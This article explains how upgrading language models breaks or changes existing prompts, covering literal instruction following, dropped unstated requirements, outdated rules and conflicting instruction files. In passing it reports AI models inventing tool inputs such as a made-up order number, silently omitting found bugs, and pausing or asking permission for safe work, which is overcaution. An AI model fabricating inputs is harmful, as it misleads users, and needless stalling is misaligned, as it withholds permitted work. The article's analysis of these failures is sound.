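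In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, the comparison closest to a model upgrade is between Qwen2.5-72B and the newer Qwen3 models. The older model's call rate varied by at least 97 percentage points across question wordings on each of three kinds of task. In Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more, it varied by at most 8 points. The newer generation may be less sensitive to wording, but the smaller Qwen3 models varied by as much as 43 points, and none of the Qwen3 models was the same size as the older one.

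A decisive experiment would extend the controlled test of emphasis outlined earlier to two successive versions of one model, using native tool calling and keeping the tools and effort setting the same. It would compare bare, plain and emphatic descriptions, and place the same text either in the tool description or elsewhere in the system prompt. When two tools could plausibly do the task, it would list each one first in half the trials.

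The main result would be how much more the new version responds to emphasis than the old one:

`D = [L(new, emphatic) - L(new, plain)] - [L(old, emphatic) - L(old, plain)]`

L is the log-odds of a call, and the researchers would calculate D separately for requests that need the tool and requests that don't. A D close to zero would suggest that any extra calls come from a higher starting tendency to call the tool, while a positive D would suggest that they come from a stronger response to emphasis.

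The experiment would also have to phrase each request in many ways. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski went from five question wordings to ten, the range of the accuracy gap between two models on the molecule questions typically almost tripled. The experiment would also have to cover several upgrades, since one upgrade can reverse the effect of the previous one, as happened with tool use after Opus 4.6.

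## Newer models that do exactly what the prompt says

An upgrade can also change how a model reads instructions that have nothing to do with tools. Most prompts leave a lot for the model to infer, such as that a formatting rule carries over from one section to the next, or that a ban on slang doesn't cover a customer's own words. As long as the model infers these things, nobody notices the omissions. A newer model that infers less can follow the same prompt word for word and still produce something the developer didn't want.

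### From GPT-4.1 to Sonnet 5

OpenAI warned developers about this in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1. According to its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions more closely and more literally than its predecessors, which inferred more freely what people meant. Prompts that worked well on other models might need changes because GPT-4.1 inferred implicit rules less strongly. Developers have to spell out more, but OpenAI says that when the model does something unexpected, one firm, clear sentence is "almost always sufficient" to correct it.

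OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* warns that GPT-4.1 could leave out essential details or include too much when told "Do not include irrelevant information," because the instruction doesn't define what is irrelevant. The guide suggests replacing it with an instruction that names the topic and lists what to exclude, such as personal anecdotes and side discussions.

Later that year, Anthropic gave similar advice in a guide to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, writing that customers who wanted the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier Claude models might have to ask for it. A developer moving from Sonnet 3.7 might have a prompt that reads only "Create an analytics dashboard". Anthropic's improved version adds "Include as many relevant features and interactions as possible" and a request to go beyond the basics. A developer who wants animations should ask for those too.

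The warnings became more specific with Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026. According to the summary of the migration guide in rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Feels Like It Broke Your Prompts*, the model applies a rule only to the cases the prompt names and does only the work it is asked to do. Anthropic repeated both points for Opus 4.8 in May and again in *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June.

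Both models follow prompts most literally at lower effort levels, so a team that lowers the effort setting to save money during an upgrade may see more of this literal behaviour. Anthropic describes the advantage as precision, and says Sonnet 5 generally does better with carefully tuned prompts, in pipelines that need predictable behaviour, and in structured extraction, where a model pulls set fields out of documents.

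The guides are the companies' descriptions of their own models. They are good evidence that the companies noticed a change, but they don't report how often an old and a new model departed from the wording of the same instruction, so it's hard to tell from them how large the change was.

### A question taken as a question

Some users who ask a coding agent "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" want a list of ideas, and others want the agent to edit the function. Anthropic says its latest models will sometimes give only the suggestions, and recommends writing "Change this function to improve its performance" instead.

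A developer can't rewrite what users type, so Anthropic also offers text for the system prompt. One block tells the model to edit by default and to infer "the most useful likely action" when the user's intent is unclear. Another tells it to research and recommend until the user explicitly asks for changes.

The second block is worth checking for after a model swap. A team might have added it because the old model started editing files whenever a user mentioned them. A more literal successor already waits for a clear request, and the block makes it wait for an even clearer one. A user who asks "could you fix the login page?" may then get a long explanation instead of a fix.

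An ambiguous verb can cause similar trouble. rentierdigital instructed the model to "check the current project structure" before suggesting code changes. Opus 4.6 listed the project's files every time, but Opus 4.7 skipped this and made suggestions from memory, some of which no longer matched the project. rentierdigital attributes this to literal reading, since "check" can mean using a tool or thinking about something. That explanation is doubtful because most people told to check a folder would open it. Opus 4.7 also calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 in general, which would produce the same result however the model understood the verb.

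### A rule without its scope or exceptions

Suppose the shop's agent also writes a weekly summary of policy changes, with sections on returns, shipping and refunds. The prompt says "Start the returns section with a one-sentence answer." The old model starts all three sections that way, as the developer intended. A newer model that follows the prompt literally does it only for returns. The new prompt should say "Start every section with a one-sentence answer." Anthropic gives similar advice for Opus 4.8, with the sample wording "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one".

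In that case the model applies the rule too narrowly. It can also apply a rule too widely if the prompt's author relied on an unstated exception. rentierdigital runs a generator of product descriptions with the rule "never use exclamation marks". Opus 4.6 followed the rule in its own prose and left quoted customer reviews alone. After the upgrade, Opus 4.7 removed the exclamation marks from a review that had read "Best deal this summer!!!" The change matters little to readers, but a shop that presents its reviews as verbatim would now be publishing altered ones.

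The rewritten rule keeps the word "never" but bans exclamation marks "anywhere in the generated product prose" and exempts verbatim reviews. Softening it to "avoid exclamation marks" would have weakened it in the product descriptions, where it worked, and might not have protected the reviews. rentierdigital concludes that developers should leave their "never" rules alone and fix the ones that say "once" or "always". The example doesn't quite support this, since the rule that failed was a "never" rule that didn't specify which text it covered.

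The same pipeline's prompt included an instruction to confirm the shipping policy once per conversation. Opus 4.6 would confirm it again if the customer started a new order or changed the destination to another country. Opus 4.7 confirmed it only once, even when the customer brought up a new international order fifteen messages later. The revised prompt keeps "once" for ordinary conversations and lists three reasons to confirm again: a new order, a change between domestic and international shipping, or a direct question from the customer.

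These are one developer's observations, without a count of changed outputs or a side-by-side run of the two models, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

OpenAI warns of a related problem when a prompt says the model "must" call a tool before responding. If the model doesn't have the information the tool needs, it may invent the inputs or leave them empty. For example, the shop's order lookup needs an order number. If a customer asks "where's my parcel?" without giving one, an agent that has to call the tool might make up a number. OpenAI suggests adding a sentence that tells the model to ask the user for whatever is missing. It notes that this failure isn't unique to GPT-4.1, so a team may need that sentence whichever model it uses.

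Developers can list only the exceptions they think of. Anthropic's general advice to explain the reason for an instruction could help with the rest. For example, "Our brand voice is calm, so we don't use exclamation marks in our copy" gives a model some basis for leaving the exclamation marks in a customer's review, although neither company reports testing this on cases the prompt didn't mention.

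### A filter obeyed in full

Code review is the clearest example of how better compliance can look like worse performance. A team's review agent used to make too many trivial comments, so someone added "only report high-severity issues" to its prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model might follow this exact instruction literally and report fewer issues.

Some invented numbers show what happens. A code change contains 10 bugs, of which 3 are severe. The old model finds 7 of them, including 2 of the severe ones, and reports all 7 despite the rule. The new model finds 9, including all 3 severe ones, and reports only those 3. Recall is the share of the bugs present that the agent reports:

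`recall = bugs reported / bugs present`

| | Old model, filter in prompt | New model, filter in prompt | New model, report everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Bugs reported | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Recall on all 10 bugs | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| Recall on the 3 severe bugs | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The new model looks far worse than the old one on all 10 bugs, but it does better on the severe bugs, which are the only ones the prompt asked for. The result therefore depends on which bugs the team's test counts as worth reporting. If the team built its test from the old agent's comments that reviewers had accepted, the test will contain many lesser bugs, and the five that only the old model reported will count as negative flips.

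The old agent's output was therefore an unwritten compromise. The rule discouraged trivial comments, but the model followed it only in part, and the team liked the result. The new model follows the rule fully, so it no longer reports the lesser bugs. If the team wants those reports back, it never wanted only high-severity issues.

Anthropic describes this pattern in more detail for Opus 4.8. The model may investigate the code as thoroughly as before and find the bugs, but leave out those it judges to be below the prompt's threshold for reporting. Precision, the share of reported findings that are real bugs, typically rises, while measured recall can fall. Anthropic calls this "likely a harness effect, not a capability regression" and says that Opus 4.8 has higher recall and precision than earlier models in its internal tests. It doesn't publish the figures, and a model that really missed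 more bugs would also have lower measured recall, so a team that sees recall fall should look at the unreported findings before accepting this explanation.

The remedy is to separate finding issues from filtering them. In the first pass, the model reports every issue, even uncertain ones, and gives each a severity and a confidence level. A second step then filters what the developer sees, using either ordinary code that keeps findings marked "high" or another model call that verifies each finding. In its sample text, Anthropic tells the model that the goal of the first pass is coverage, because "it is better to surface a finding that later gets filtered out" than to lose a real bug.

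In the example, the first pass returns nine bugs and a strict second pass keeps three. The developer sees the same three bugs the new model would have reported under the old rule, but the team can now inspect the other six as well. Suppose the new model had rated one of the severe bugs as moderate. If the filter were in the prompt, that bug would be missing from the report, and the team couldn't tell whether the model had missed it or had found it and filtered it out. With two passes, the log shows the bug and its incorrect severity rating, and the team can lower the threshold without running another review.

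With a second pass, the model has to write up more findings, more false alarms reach the filter, and a model acting as the filter can also misjudge severity. Anthropic says the report-everything wording can be used without a second pass, but then the team sees the trivial comments again.

Teams that want a single pass can define the reporting threshold in the prompt. Anthropic's sample prompt has the model report any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a test failure or a misleading result, and allows it to omit only style and naming issues. This wording replaces "high-severity", a term that each model version can interpret differently, with consequences that the model can check in the code. Anthropic recommends testing whether the new wording improves recall or F1, a score that combines recall with precision.

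### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The shipping and exclamation-mark rules were in the prompt, but developers also depend on behaviour that the old model happened to provide without being asked. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to such behaviour when the model changes.

The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 requirements, such as reminding travellers about visas. GPT-4o extracted some from existing prompts, proposed others by reasoning about possible failures, and derived the rest from mistakes smaller models made. Three people reviewed the list, and the researchers kept every requirement that at least one reviewer considered important.

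Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often. A script or a language model then checked each output against all 20, including the 10 the prompt omitted. In a manually checked sample, the language-model judgments matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

Yang and colleagues studied upgrades by comparing the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o with one another, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 models with one another. They compared the results for each requirement in each prompt. Most results improved or changed by less than 1%, but 22.9% got worse.

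After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt didn't state, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August version of GPT-4o was on average 48% less likely than the May version to "produce skimmable outputs" and 14% less likely to mention customer support information. The two versions' names differ only in the date, so a developer who hadn't pinned the version could have received the change without asking for it.

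The study measures defaults, or what a model does when the prompt doesn't specify something. It can't show that models have become more literal, because all the models it compared came out before GPT-4.1, and a default can change for reasons unrelated to how a model interprets instructions. The prompts were also synthetic and covered only 60 requirements, so the percentages may not carry over to a real application. The findings still support stating the most important requirements in the prompt, whatever caused the drift.

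Stating all of them can make models less likely to meet each one, though. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but compliance with others fell without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a requirement to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. Models released since then may handle long lists much better, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following longer instructions, so these figures probably understate compliance for a prompt written in late 2026.

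Many requirements also don't need to be in the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best with formatting, such as opening with a summary, and much worse with requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warnings about the weather. Similarly, without being told to, the shop's agent will probably write tidy paragraphs but may not mention that swimwear is non-returnable.

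Yang and colleagues used this to shorten prompts automatically. Their program tried different combinations of stated and unstated requirements on Llama 3.3 and kept the combination that met the most requirements. Accuracy rose by 3.8% while the prompts became 41% to 45% shorter. The best combination depends on what a model does by default, so a team would have to repeat the search after switching models. The researchers recommend keeping one stable list of requirements outside the prompt and checking every new model against the whole list.

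### Whether the prompt or the model is at fault

Within hours of Opus 4.7's release, rentierdigital reports, social media was full of claims that everything had changed and developers needed to audit all their prompts. For users whose unchanged prompts now give worse results on the same tasks, the upgrade is a regression. But rentierdigital sides with the provider, arguing that the prompts "were always incomplete" and that Opus 4.6 had been filling gaps that Opus 4.7 no longer fills.

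The providers' best argument is that a model's guesses about what a prompt leaves out are unreliable even without an upgrade. Yang and colleagues found that how often a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when the prompt left the requirement out as when the prompt stated it. A developer who relies on these guesses can therefore lose a behaviour by editing an unrelated line. With a more literal model, the developer controls the behaviour by writing it down, and OpenAI's promise that one sentence is usually enough makes this sound easy.

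The sentence is easy to add once the developer knows it is missing. But the developer can't tell from the logs which rules depended on an unwritten exception, and rentierdigital found the altered reviews only after the generator had produced them. A prompt with hundreds of lines may contain dozens of these rules, and whoever wrote them may have forgotten the exceptions or never been aware of them.

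Much of the disagreement is about whether an instruction includes what a sensible reader would infer from it. In its general prompting guide, Anthropic suggests testing this by showing the prompt to a colleague who has little context and asking them to follow it. If the colleague is confused, Claude will be too.

Under Anthropic's test, the prompt is at fault in some of these examples but not all. A colleague told to report only high-severity issues would report the three severe bugs, so the fault there lies with the prompt. A colleague asked to suggest some changes would probably just suggest some, and it would be hard to blame them. But nobody told to avoid exclamation marks in product descriptions would start editing customers' reviews. That prompt passes the test and the model still gets it wrong, so "the prompt was incomplete" is a weak defence. The shipping rule is harder to judge,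 because some colleagues would confirm the policy again for a new order and others would take "once" literally.

It is also unclear how many prompts are affected. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 performs well on unchanged Opus 4.7 prompts, and it makes similar statements about Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. rentierdigital estimates that 90% of a well-written Opus 4.6 prompt can stay the same on Opus 4.7, but that is a guess based on one person's prompts, and the remaining 10% could easily include an important rule.

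### Models that fill gaps or ask questions

Newer models haven't all become more literal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, almost a year and a half after GPT-4.1, and describes it quite differently. When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI says, Astra infers minor missing details from context and asks the user when the answer would affect the result. Earlier models were more likely to assume an answer and carry on.

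Asking a question avoids both a wrong guess and an overly literal answer, but it can stop the work. In a chat with the shop's agent, answering takes the customer a few seconds. In an overnight job, the model may ask at 1 a.m. and wait until someone arrives at the office. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra can stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

OpenAI's sample prompts for Astra address the same ambiguity as in "can you suggest some changes". One tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work, and not to stop after acknowledging that it can. Without an instruction like this, an agent asked "Can you cancel my order?" might say that it can but not cancel the order. Another tells the model to do all the work it already has permission for before asking a question, so that the user has a finished result to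 approve.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, still needs some of this text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests telling it to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them and carry on.

Anthropic's models have also varied in how literally they follow prompts. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to add unrequested files and features, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 kept closer to the prompt's wording. Opus 5 does some of both. Anthropic warns that it may take a severity filter literally but can also expand a task by adding steps or applying its own judgment about what the task should be. For narrow tasks, Anthropic's sample instruction begins "Deliver what was asked, at the scope intended."

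The late-2026 version of Anthropic's general guide lists literal instruction following as a distinctive feature of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not of any later model. The later models may infer more, or Anthropic may just no longer consider the behaviour new. The guide still recommends the longer dashboard prompt, which includes "Go beyond the basics", for all current Claude models. A developer who added that line because Claude 4 built only what the prompt named should check what Opus 5 builds with it, since Opus 5 may go beyond the basics without being asked.

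## Outdated rules and conflicts between instruction files

A clear, complete rule can still make a newer model perform worse. Cat Wu's team at Anthropic found instructions in Claude Code's old prompt that were right about 90% of the time. An instruction like that helps a model that would otherwise be right 70% of the time, but makes one that would be right 97% of the time worse. This is over-specification, which means prescribing steps or rules when the model would do as well or better without them.

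### How a good rule becomes a bad one

Suppose a rule gives the right result on a share r of requests, the model gets a share q right without the rule, and it follows the rule on a share c. If the model ignores the rule at random, and then does what it would have done anyway, adding the rule changes the share of right results by

`change = c × (r - q)`

The rule helps as long as r is higher than q. The table uses Wu's 90% for r and invented numbers for everything else.

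| | Follows the rule (c) | Right without the rule (q) | Right with the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 70% | 86% | +16 points |
| New model | 100% | 97% | 90% | -7 points |

The rule helped the old model but hurts the new one, which has better judgement, and the harm affects every request because the new model follows the rule more consistently. A team that compares the two models with the same prompt won't notice, because the score still rises from 86% to 90%. The team would have to run the new model without the rule to find that it scores another seven points higher.

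The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some rules exist to prevent rare disasters. With this rule, the new model gets 70 fewer requests right out of every 1,000. The rule is still worth keeping if, in those 1,000 requests, it also prevents one disaster as harmful as 100 ordinary mistakes.

### Claude Code's rule on comments

Claude Code's instructions used to allow at most one short line of comments. Anthropic has replaced that rule with an instruction to write code that reads like the surrounding code and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

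Both rules lead to the same result for a small fix in a file with hardly any comments. They differ when a user has the model add a function to a library where every function opens with three paragraphs about its inputs. Under the old rule, the model writes one line or nothing, and a reviewer has to ask for the rest. Under the new rule, it writes three paragraphs to match the other functions. The new rule is right in more cases because the model follows the surrounding code instead of a fixed limit.

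The new rule would probably have worked badly on the old models, because they often wrote incorrect comments and would have written more of them to match a well-documented file. The rule also gives no guidance in a new project, which has no surrounding code to match. If a file already contains a difficult, unexplained algorithm, following the rule means leaving the next one unexplained too. In those cases the result depends on the model's judgement, which Anthropic says is now good enough.

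### Corrections that overshoot

Other old rules fail because they correct a tendency that the new model doesn't have. Suppose the shop's old agent wrote 180-word replies, and "Be concise" cut them to 100. A successor that writes 110 words without the instruction might write only 60 with it and leave out the return deadline. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that broad brevity instructions can make replies too short, since GPT-5.6 is already more concise than GPT-5.5. For short answers, it suggests listing what the model must keep, such as the conclusion, the supporting evidence and any important caveat.

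Claude's formatting habits have also reversed. Earlier models overused bullet points and bold text in chat, so many prompts contain rules against them. Anthropic's *為 Claude Fable 5.1 撰寫提示*, the Chinese edition of its guide to that model, reports that Fable 5.1 uses less bold and fewer headings and lists than earlier models. Anthropic recommends deleting the old rules or replacing them with a description of when formatting helps.

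The same guide describes prompts that told the model to save all its findings for the final response. Developers wrote these because some earlier models gave constant updates. Fable 5.1 gives fewer updates than Fable 5, so users may go minutes without an update from a working agent. Anthropic advises removing the old instruction before adding a request for updates. If a developer only adds the request, the prompt will contain conflicting instructions.

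An outdated instruction can change which model answers. Developers often asked older models to show their reasoning because it improved the answers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that telling the model to repeat or explain its internal reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal, which causes more requests to fall back to Opus 4.8. The customer may then get an answer from the model the developer was trying to replace. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't retry this kind of refusal, so the application has to handle it.

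### What providers report about shorter prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers not to carry over every instruction from an older prompt. Many of those instructions spell out each step because weaker models needed that detail to stay on task. With GPT-5.5, the same instructions may "add noise, narrow the model's search space, or lead to overly mechanical answers".

The guide advises against prompts that dictate each step, such as inspecting A, then inspecting B, then comparing every field, and eventually explaining the result to the user. Its preferred customer service prompt instead describes the finished job. The model must decide eligibility from the policy and account data, complete any allowed action before replying, and ask for the smallest missing detail if evidence is missing. OpenAI reserves words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for requirements with no exceptions,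 such as safety rules and required output fields. The guide gives no measurements to support any of this advice.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its own coding-agent tests, while total tokens fell by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. It doesn't report how many runs the sample contained or what text it removed. It is also unclear whether the 10–15% gain is relative or in points. A score of 60 would rise to 66–69 if the gain is relative, and to 70–75 if it is in points.

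The figures also don't include a comparison with an older model. If GPT-5.5 would have gained just as much from the leaner prompts, the original prompts were already too long before the upgrade.

The largest reported cut is to Claude Code's system prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Instructions for using tools had appeared in both the system prompt and the tool descriptions, and Anthropic kept the copy in the descriptions. It moved the directions for verification and code review into skills, which the model loads when it needs them. The result therefore suggests that the model doesn't need most of the text at the start of every session, but it doesn't show that 80% of the instructions were useless.

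Anthropic also found that examples of how to use a tool limited what its newest models tried. It now prefers informative parameters, such as a status field that accepts only "pending", "in_progress" or "completed". Yet Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 recommends adding a complete worked example to the prompt because the model sometimes reproduces passages from its sources without marking them as quotations. OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.6 to keep examples that express a product requirement or correct a fault they have measured.

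For Fable 5, Anthropic warns that skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" and can lower output quality. It says one brief instruction now works as well as a list of every unwanted pattern. Its guidance for Fable 5.2 is milder. Anthropic describes the move from Fable 5.1 as "mostly drop-in", but its checklists for moving from Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 all end by reminding developers to review old prompts and skills. It also tells them to delete lines that ask for less thinking and to lower the effort setting instead.

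Prompts for new models are not always short. The Fable 5 guide includes more than a dozen blocks of sample text, and one is an instruction not to add abstractions or unnecessary error handling. According to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, a newsletter guide, Claude Code's prompt for smaller models includes rules like these, while Fable 5 has a stripped-down version. So Anthropic may be recommending a rule to outside developers that it has dropped from its own Fable 5 prompt. Both choices could be right, since the guide offers the text for higher effort settings and other developers' agents differ from Claude Code.

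### The same rules on GPT-4o and GPT-5

None of these reports compares the same prompts on an older and a newer model. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) makes this comparison, using three OpenAI models and GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. The first prompt contained only the question, and the second added a request to think step by step. The third called the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and gave it four rules, including a ban on outside common sense and an order to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem.

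| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini (100 problems) | GPT-4o (100 problems) | GPT-5 (100 problems) | GPT-5 (1,317 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Four rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

The rules gave the best results on both older models but lost to the step-by-step request on GPT-5. Khan calls this a "prompting inversion".

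In one problem, the rules kept GPT-4o from adjusting for no-shows twice. A host has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up, so the answer is 12 bags. Under the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o first reduced the guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave 9. With the rules in place, it used the 16 invited guests.

GPT-5 needed this protection much less, and the ban on common sense sometimes made it misread ordinary English. In one problem, a phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. GPT-5 added two years to one and got three, but the problem's author meant two. In another, a lemonade seller sells more cups "at the same price". GPT-5 read this as possibly meaning the same total revenue and refused to answer.

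The results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. On the full set, GPT-5 made 79 errors both with the rules and with the question alone, so the rules did no worse than no instructions. The step-by-step request reduced the errors to 48, so the best result still came from a prompt. On GPT-4o, which Khan never ran on the full set, the rules gained only four problems out of 100. Even if they fixed four and broke none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. The 31 extra errors GPT-5 made with the rules, compared with the step-by-step request, are harder to attribute to chance.

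The scoring could also have favoured the four-rule prompt. Khan's program first looked for the label "Final Answer:", which only that prompt required, and could fall back on the last number in the reply. The fallback can misread "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. Khan reports that the program read over 99% of replies successfully, but a few misreadings would be enough to break an exact tie.

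The paper has other problems. Khan ran each prompt only once per problem, on one kind of task. The GPT-5 identifier is dated October 2024, ten months before GPT-5 came out, so it is unclear which model Khan tested. The paper also gives GPT-5's wrong answer to the phone problem as 12, but the printed working reaches 15. The inversion is plausible and fits the formula, but somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the inversion.

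### What a coding score can miss

"No measurable loss" is also weak evidence that Claude Code's comments didn't get worse. Coding tests mostly check whether the program works, which bad comments don't affect, so the comments could have become much worse without lowering the score. Anthropic doesn't name its evaluations in the announcement, so readers can't tell whether any of them covered comments.

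A success rate can stay the same even when a model's behaviour changes substantially. When Anthropic instructed Fable 5.1 to make only the changes a task needs, unrequested additions and committed test code fell substantially, but the rate of successful tasks did not measurably change. It follows that removing an instruction can also change a model's behaviour substantially without affecting its success rate.

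The size of the test matters as well. If a model passes about 80% of 500 tasks, two independent runs can differ by about five points through chance alone, so the test could easily miss a real loss of three points. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the agent deletes no important files in 500 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 500, or 0.6%. In a product with 100,000 sessions a week, that would be 600 sessions a week. Anthropic says it originally wrote some of its strongest guidance to prevent worst cases such as deleted files, but it doesn't give the number of tests or a margin of error.

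Other products depend on their prompts in ways that a coding agent doesn't. A coding agent can learn from the surrounding code how a team writes comments, but the shop's agent can't work out from a customer's message that swimwear is non-returnable. Deleting that line removes a fact the model has no other way of knowing. Prompt text also helped in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat product, where the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's behaviour.

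In Anthropic's defence, its staff also use Claude Code and read transcripts of that use, so it didn't rely only on scores. It can also restore a rule that turns out to matter. OpenAI's results also favour shorter prompts. The two companies' findings are a good reason for a developer to try a shorter prompt, but not to delete a rule against a failure that the developer's own tests wouldn't catch.

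### Smaller models with the longer prompt

Anthropic limited the cut to its more advanced models. The newsletter Product Compass captured the prompts that Claude Code sends and found that Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received a full version of 2,094 words. The prompt for Opus 4.8 had gone from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (69% shorter), or 514 with it off (81% shorter). These figures come from one author's captures, which don't include Opus 5.

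The difference matters to applications that use more than one model. A shop might send simple questions to a small model and complaints to a large one, with the same prompt for both. Trimming that prompt for the large model could bring back old faults in the small one. The same can happen when Fable 5.2 declines a request, because its permitted fallbacks, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, are older models. OpenAI notes that its sample prompts for the GPT-6 family address behaviour it saw in Astra, and tells developers to test them on whichever model they choose.

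### Instructions that contradict each other

Prompts can also contradict themselves, especially when several people write the parts. In a coding agent, the provider, the team that maintains CLAUDE.md and the user may each give instructions about code comments. Shihipar's team found requests in which these instructions were opposites. The model could usually still work out what the user wanted, but according to Anthropic it had to think more carefully first, so the conflict may use extra tokens and time even when the result is correct.

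OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide analyzes a contradictory prompt for an assistant that schedules medical appointments. One rule forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, but a later rule for urgent cases has the assistant assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. The prompt also requires the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, yet to tell patients in an emergency to call 911 immediately. OpenAI says that such contradictions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because GPT-5 uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile the rules, where another model might pick one.

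OpenAI's revision has the assistant skip the lookup in emergencies and assign the urgent slot after informing the patient. The first change resolves its conflict, but the second may not, because informing patients about an appointment isn't the same as getting their consent, and a model that reads literally could still treat the two rules as incompatible.

A newer model may also stop and ask. An invented scale shows why greater sensitivity to instructions could have this effect. Let v be the importance of the less important of two conflicting rules, k the model's sensitivity to instructions, and a the cost of interrupting the user. The model asks when

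`k × v > a`

With v = 1 and a = 1.5, a model with k = 1 carries on and breaks the lesser rule. A model with k = 2 asks, because asking breaks neither rule. Stating which rule takes priority reduces v almost to zero, so even a very sensitive model can carry on. Telling the model to avoid interruptions raises a, which also makes it carry on, but it then has to guess which rule to break.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than its predecessors to text in skills and files such as AGENTS.md. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make the model pause and block the work early. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing every file the model can read for instructions that could affect its behaviour.

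Reading every file by hand may not be practical. Product Compass had 166 instruction files, which makes 13,695 possible pairs, and asked Fable 5 to read them and quote both sides of any contradiction. The model found a fixed date that gave every session the wrong day, and a rule whose documentation used the pattern the rule banned. Product Compass says outputs improved after guardrails written for weaker models were deleted, but gives no measurements for that change.

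OpenAI's sample text for Astra says that if a skill makes the model pause or leave work unfinished, the model must link to the file, quote the instruction and explain how it applies. The model must also separate what the skill requires from its own interpretation. Its explanation may be wrong, but the developer can at least check whether the quoted line exists and whether it conflicts with anything else.

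Developers can create new conflicts by copying text from successive guides. OpenAI's sample policy for GPT-5.6 tells the model to report its findings and make no changes when a user asks for a plan. The Astra sample that treats "help me..." as an instruction to act also tells the model not to stop at proposing a plan. If a prompt contains both samples and a user writes "help me plan the move to the new database", the model is told both to make no changes and to carry out the move.

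Repeated rules can cause problems even when they don't conflict. OpenAI warns that repeated lines such as "ask first" and "wait for approval" can make GPT-5.6 request permission for safe, expected actions. Each author may have added such a line only once, to address a particular danger, but the model receives all the copies together. OpenAI recommends stating the policy once and naming the local actions that need no approval, such as reading files and running tests.

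### Stating an order of priority

OpenAI suggests settling conflicts by telling Astra that the user's instructions take precedence over the guidelines in a skill. This suits a coding agent whose user owns the project. It would be a bad rule for the shop, where a customer could ask the agent to skip the identity check in its refund skill, and the request would take precedence over the check.

The shop's prompt could instead rank its refund and identity rules first, the customer's request second, and guidance on tone and format last. A customer could then get a one-line answer on request, even if a style file calls for a friendly introduction, but couldn't persuade the agent to skip the identity check.

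The order also has to settle conflicts between files. OpenAI's sentence doesn't cover cases where a skill and AGENTS.md disagree and the user hasn't mentioned the subject. Moving rules from the system prompt into skills can make these conflicts harder to find, because they appear only in sessions where the model loads both files. For example, a refund skill may set a reply deadline of 24 hours while a holiday skill sets one of three days. Each may work for months until a customer asks for a refund during a holiday and the model loads both.

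## Scaffold steps that repeat what the model already does

A scaffold's code can also contain corrections for an older model's faults. A team whose coding agent kept declaring jobs finished without testing them might add a step in which a second model run checks every change. Other teams add a planning step for a model that starts editing too soon, or split jobs among subagents for a model that never delegates. If a newer model tests, plans or delegates unprompted, these steps repeat its work, and because the code runs them, the model can't skip them as it could ignore an unnecessary line in a prompt.

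### Counting the calls for one bug fix

In this invented example, a shop's developers ask a coding agent to fix a checkout page that applies a discount twice. Both the old model and the new one get the first edit slightly wrong, and running the shop's tests reveals the mistake.

The old model searches the code, reads a file, edits it and reports that it has finished, which takes four model calls. The scaffold then starts a verifier, a separate model run that reads the change, runs the tests and reports a failure in three calls. The old model makes a second edit and reports again, and the verifier takes three more calls to approve the change.

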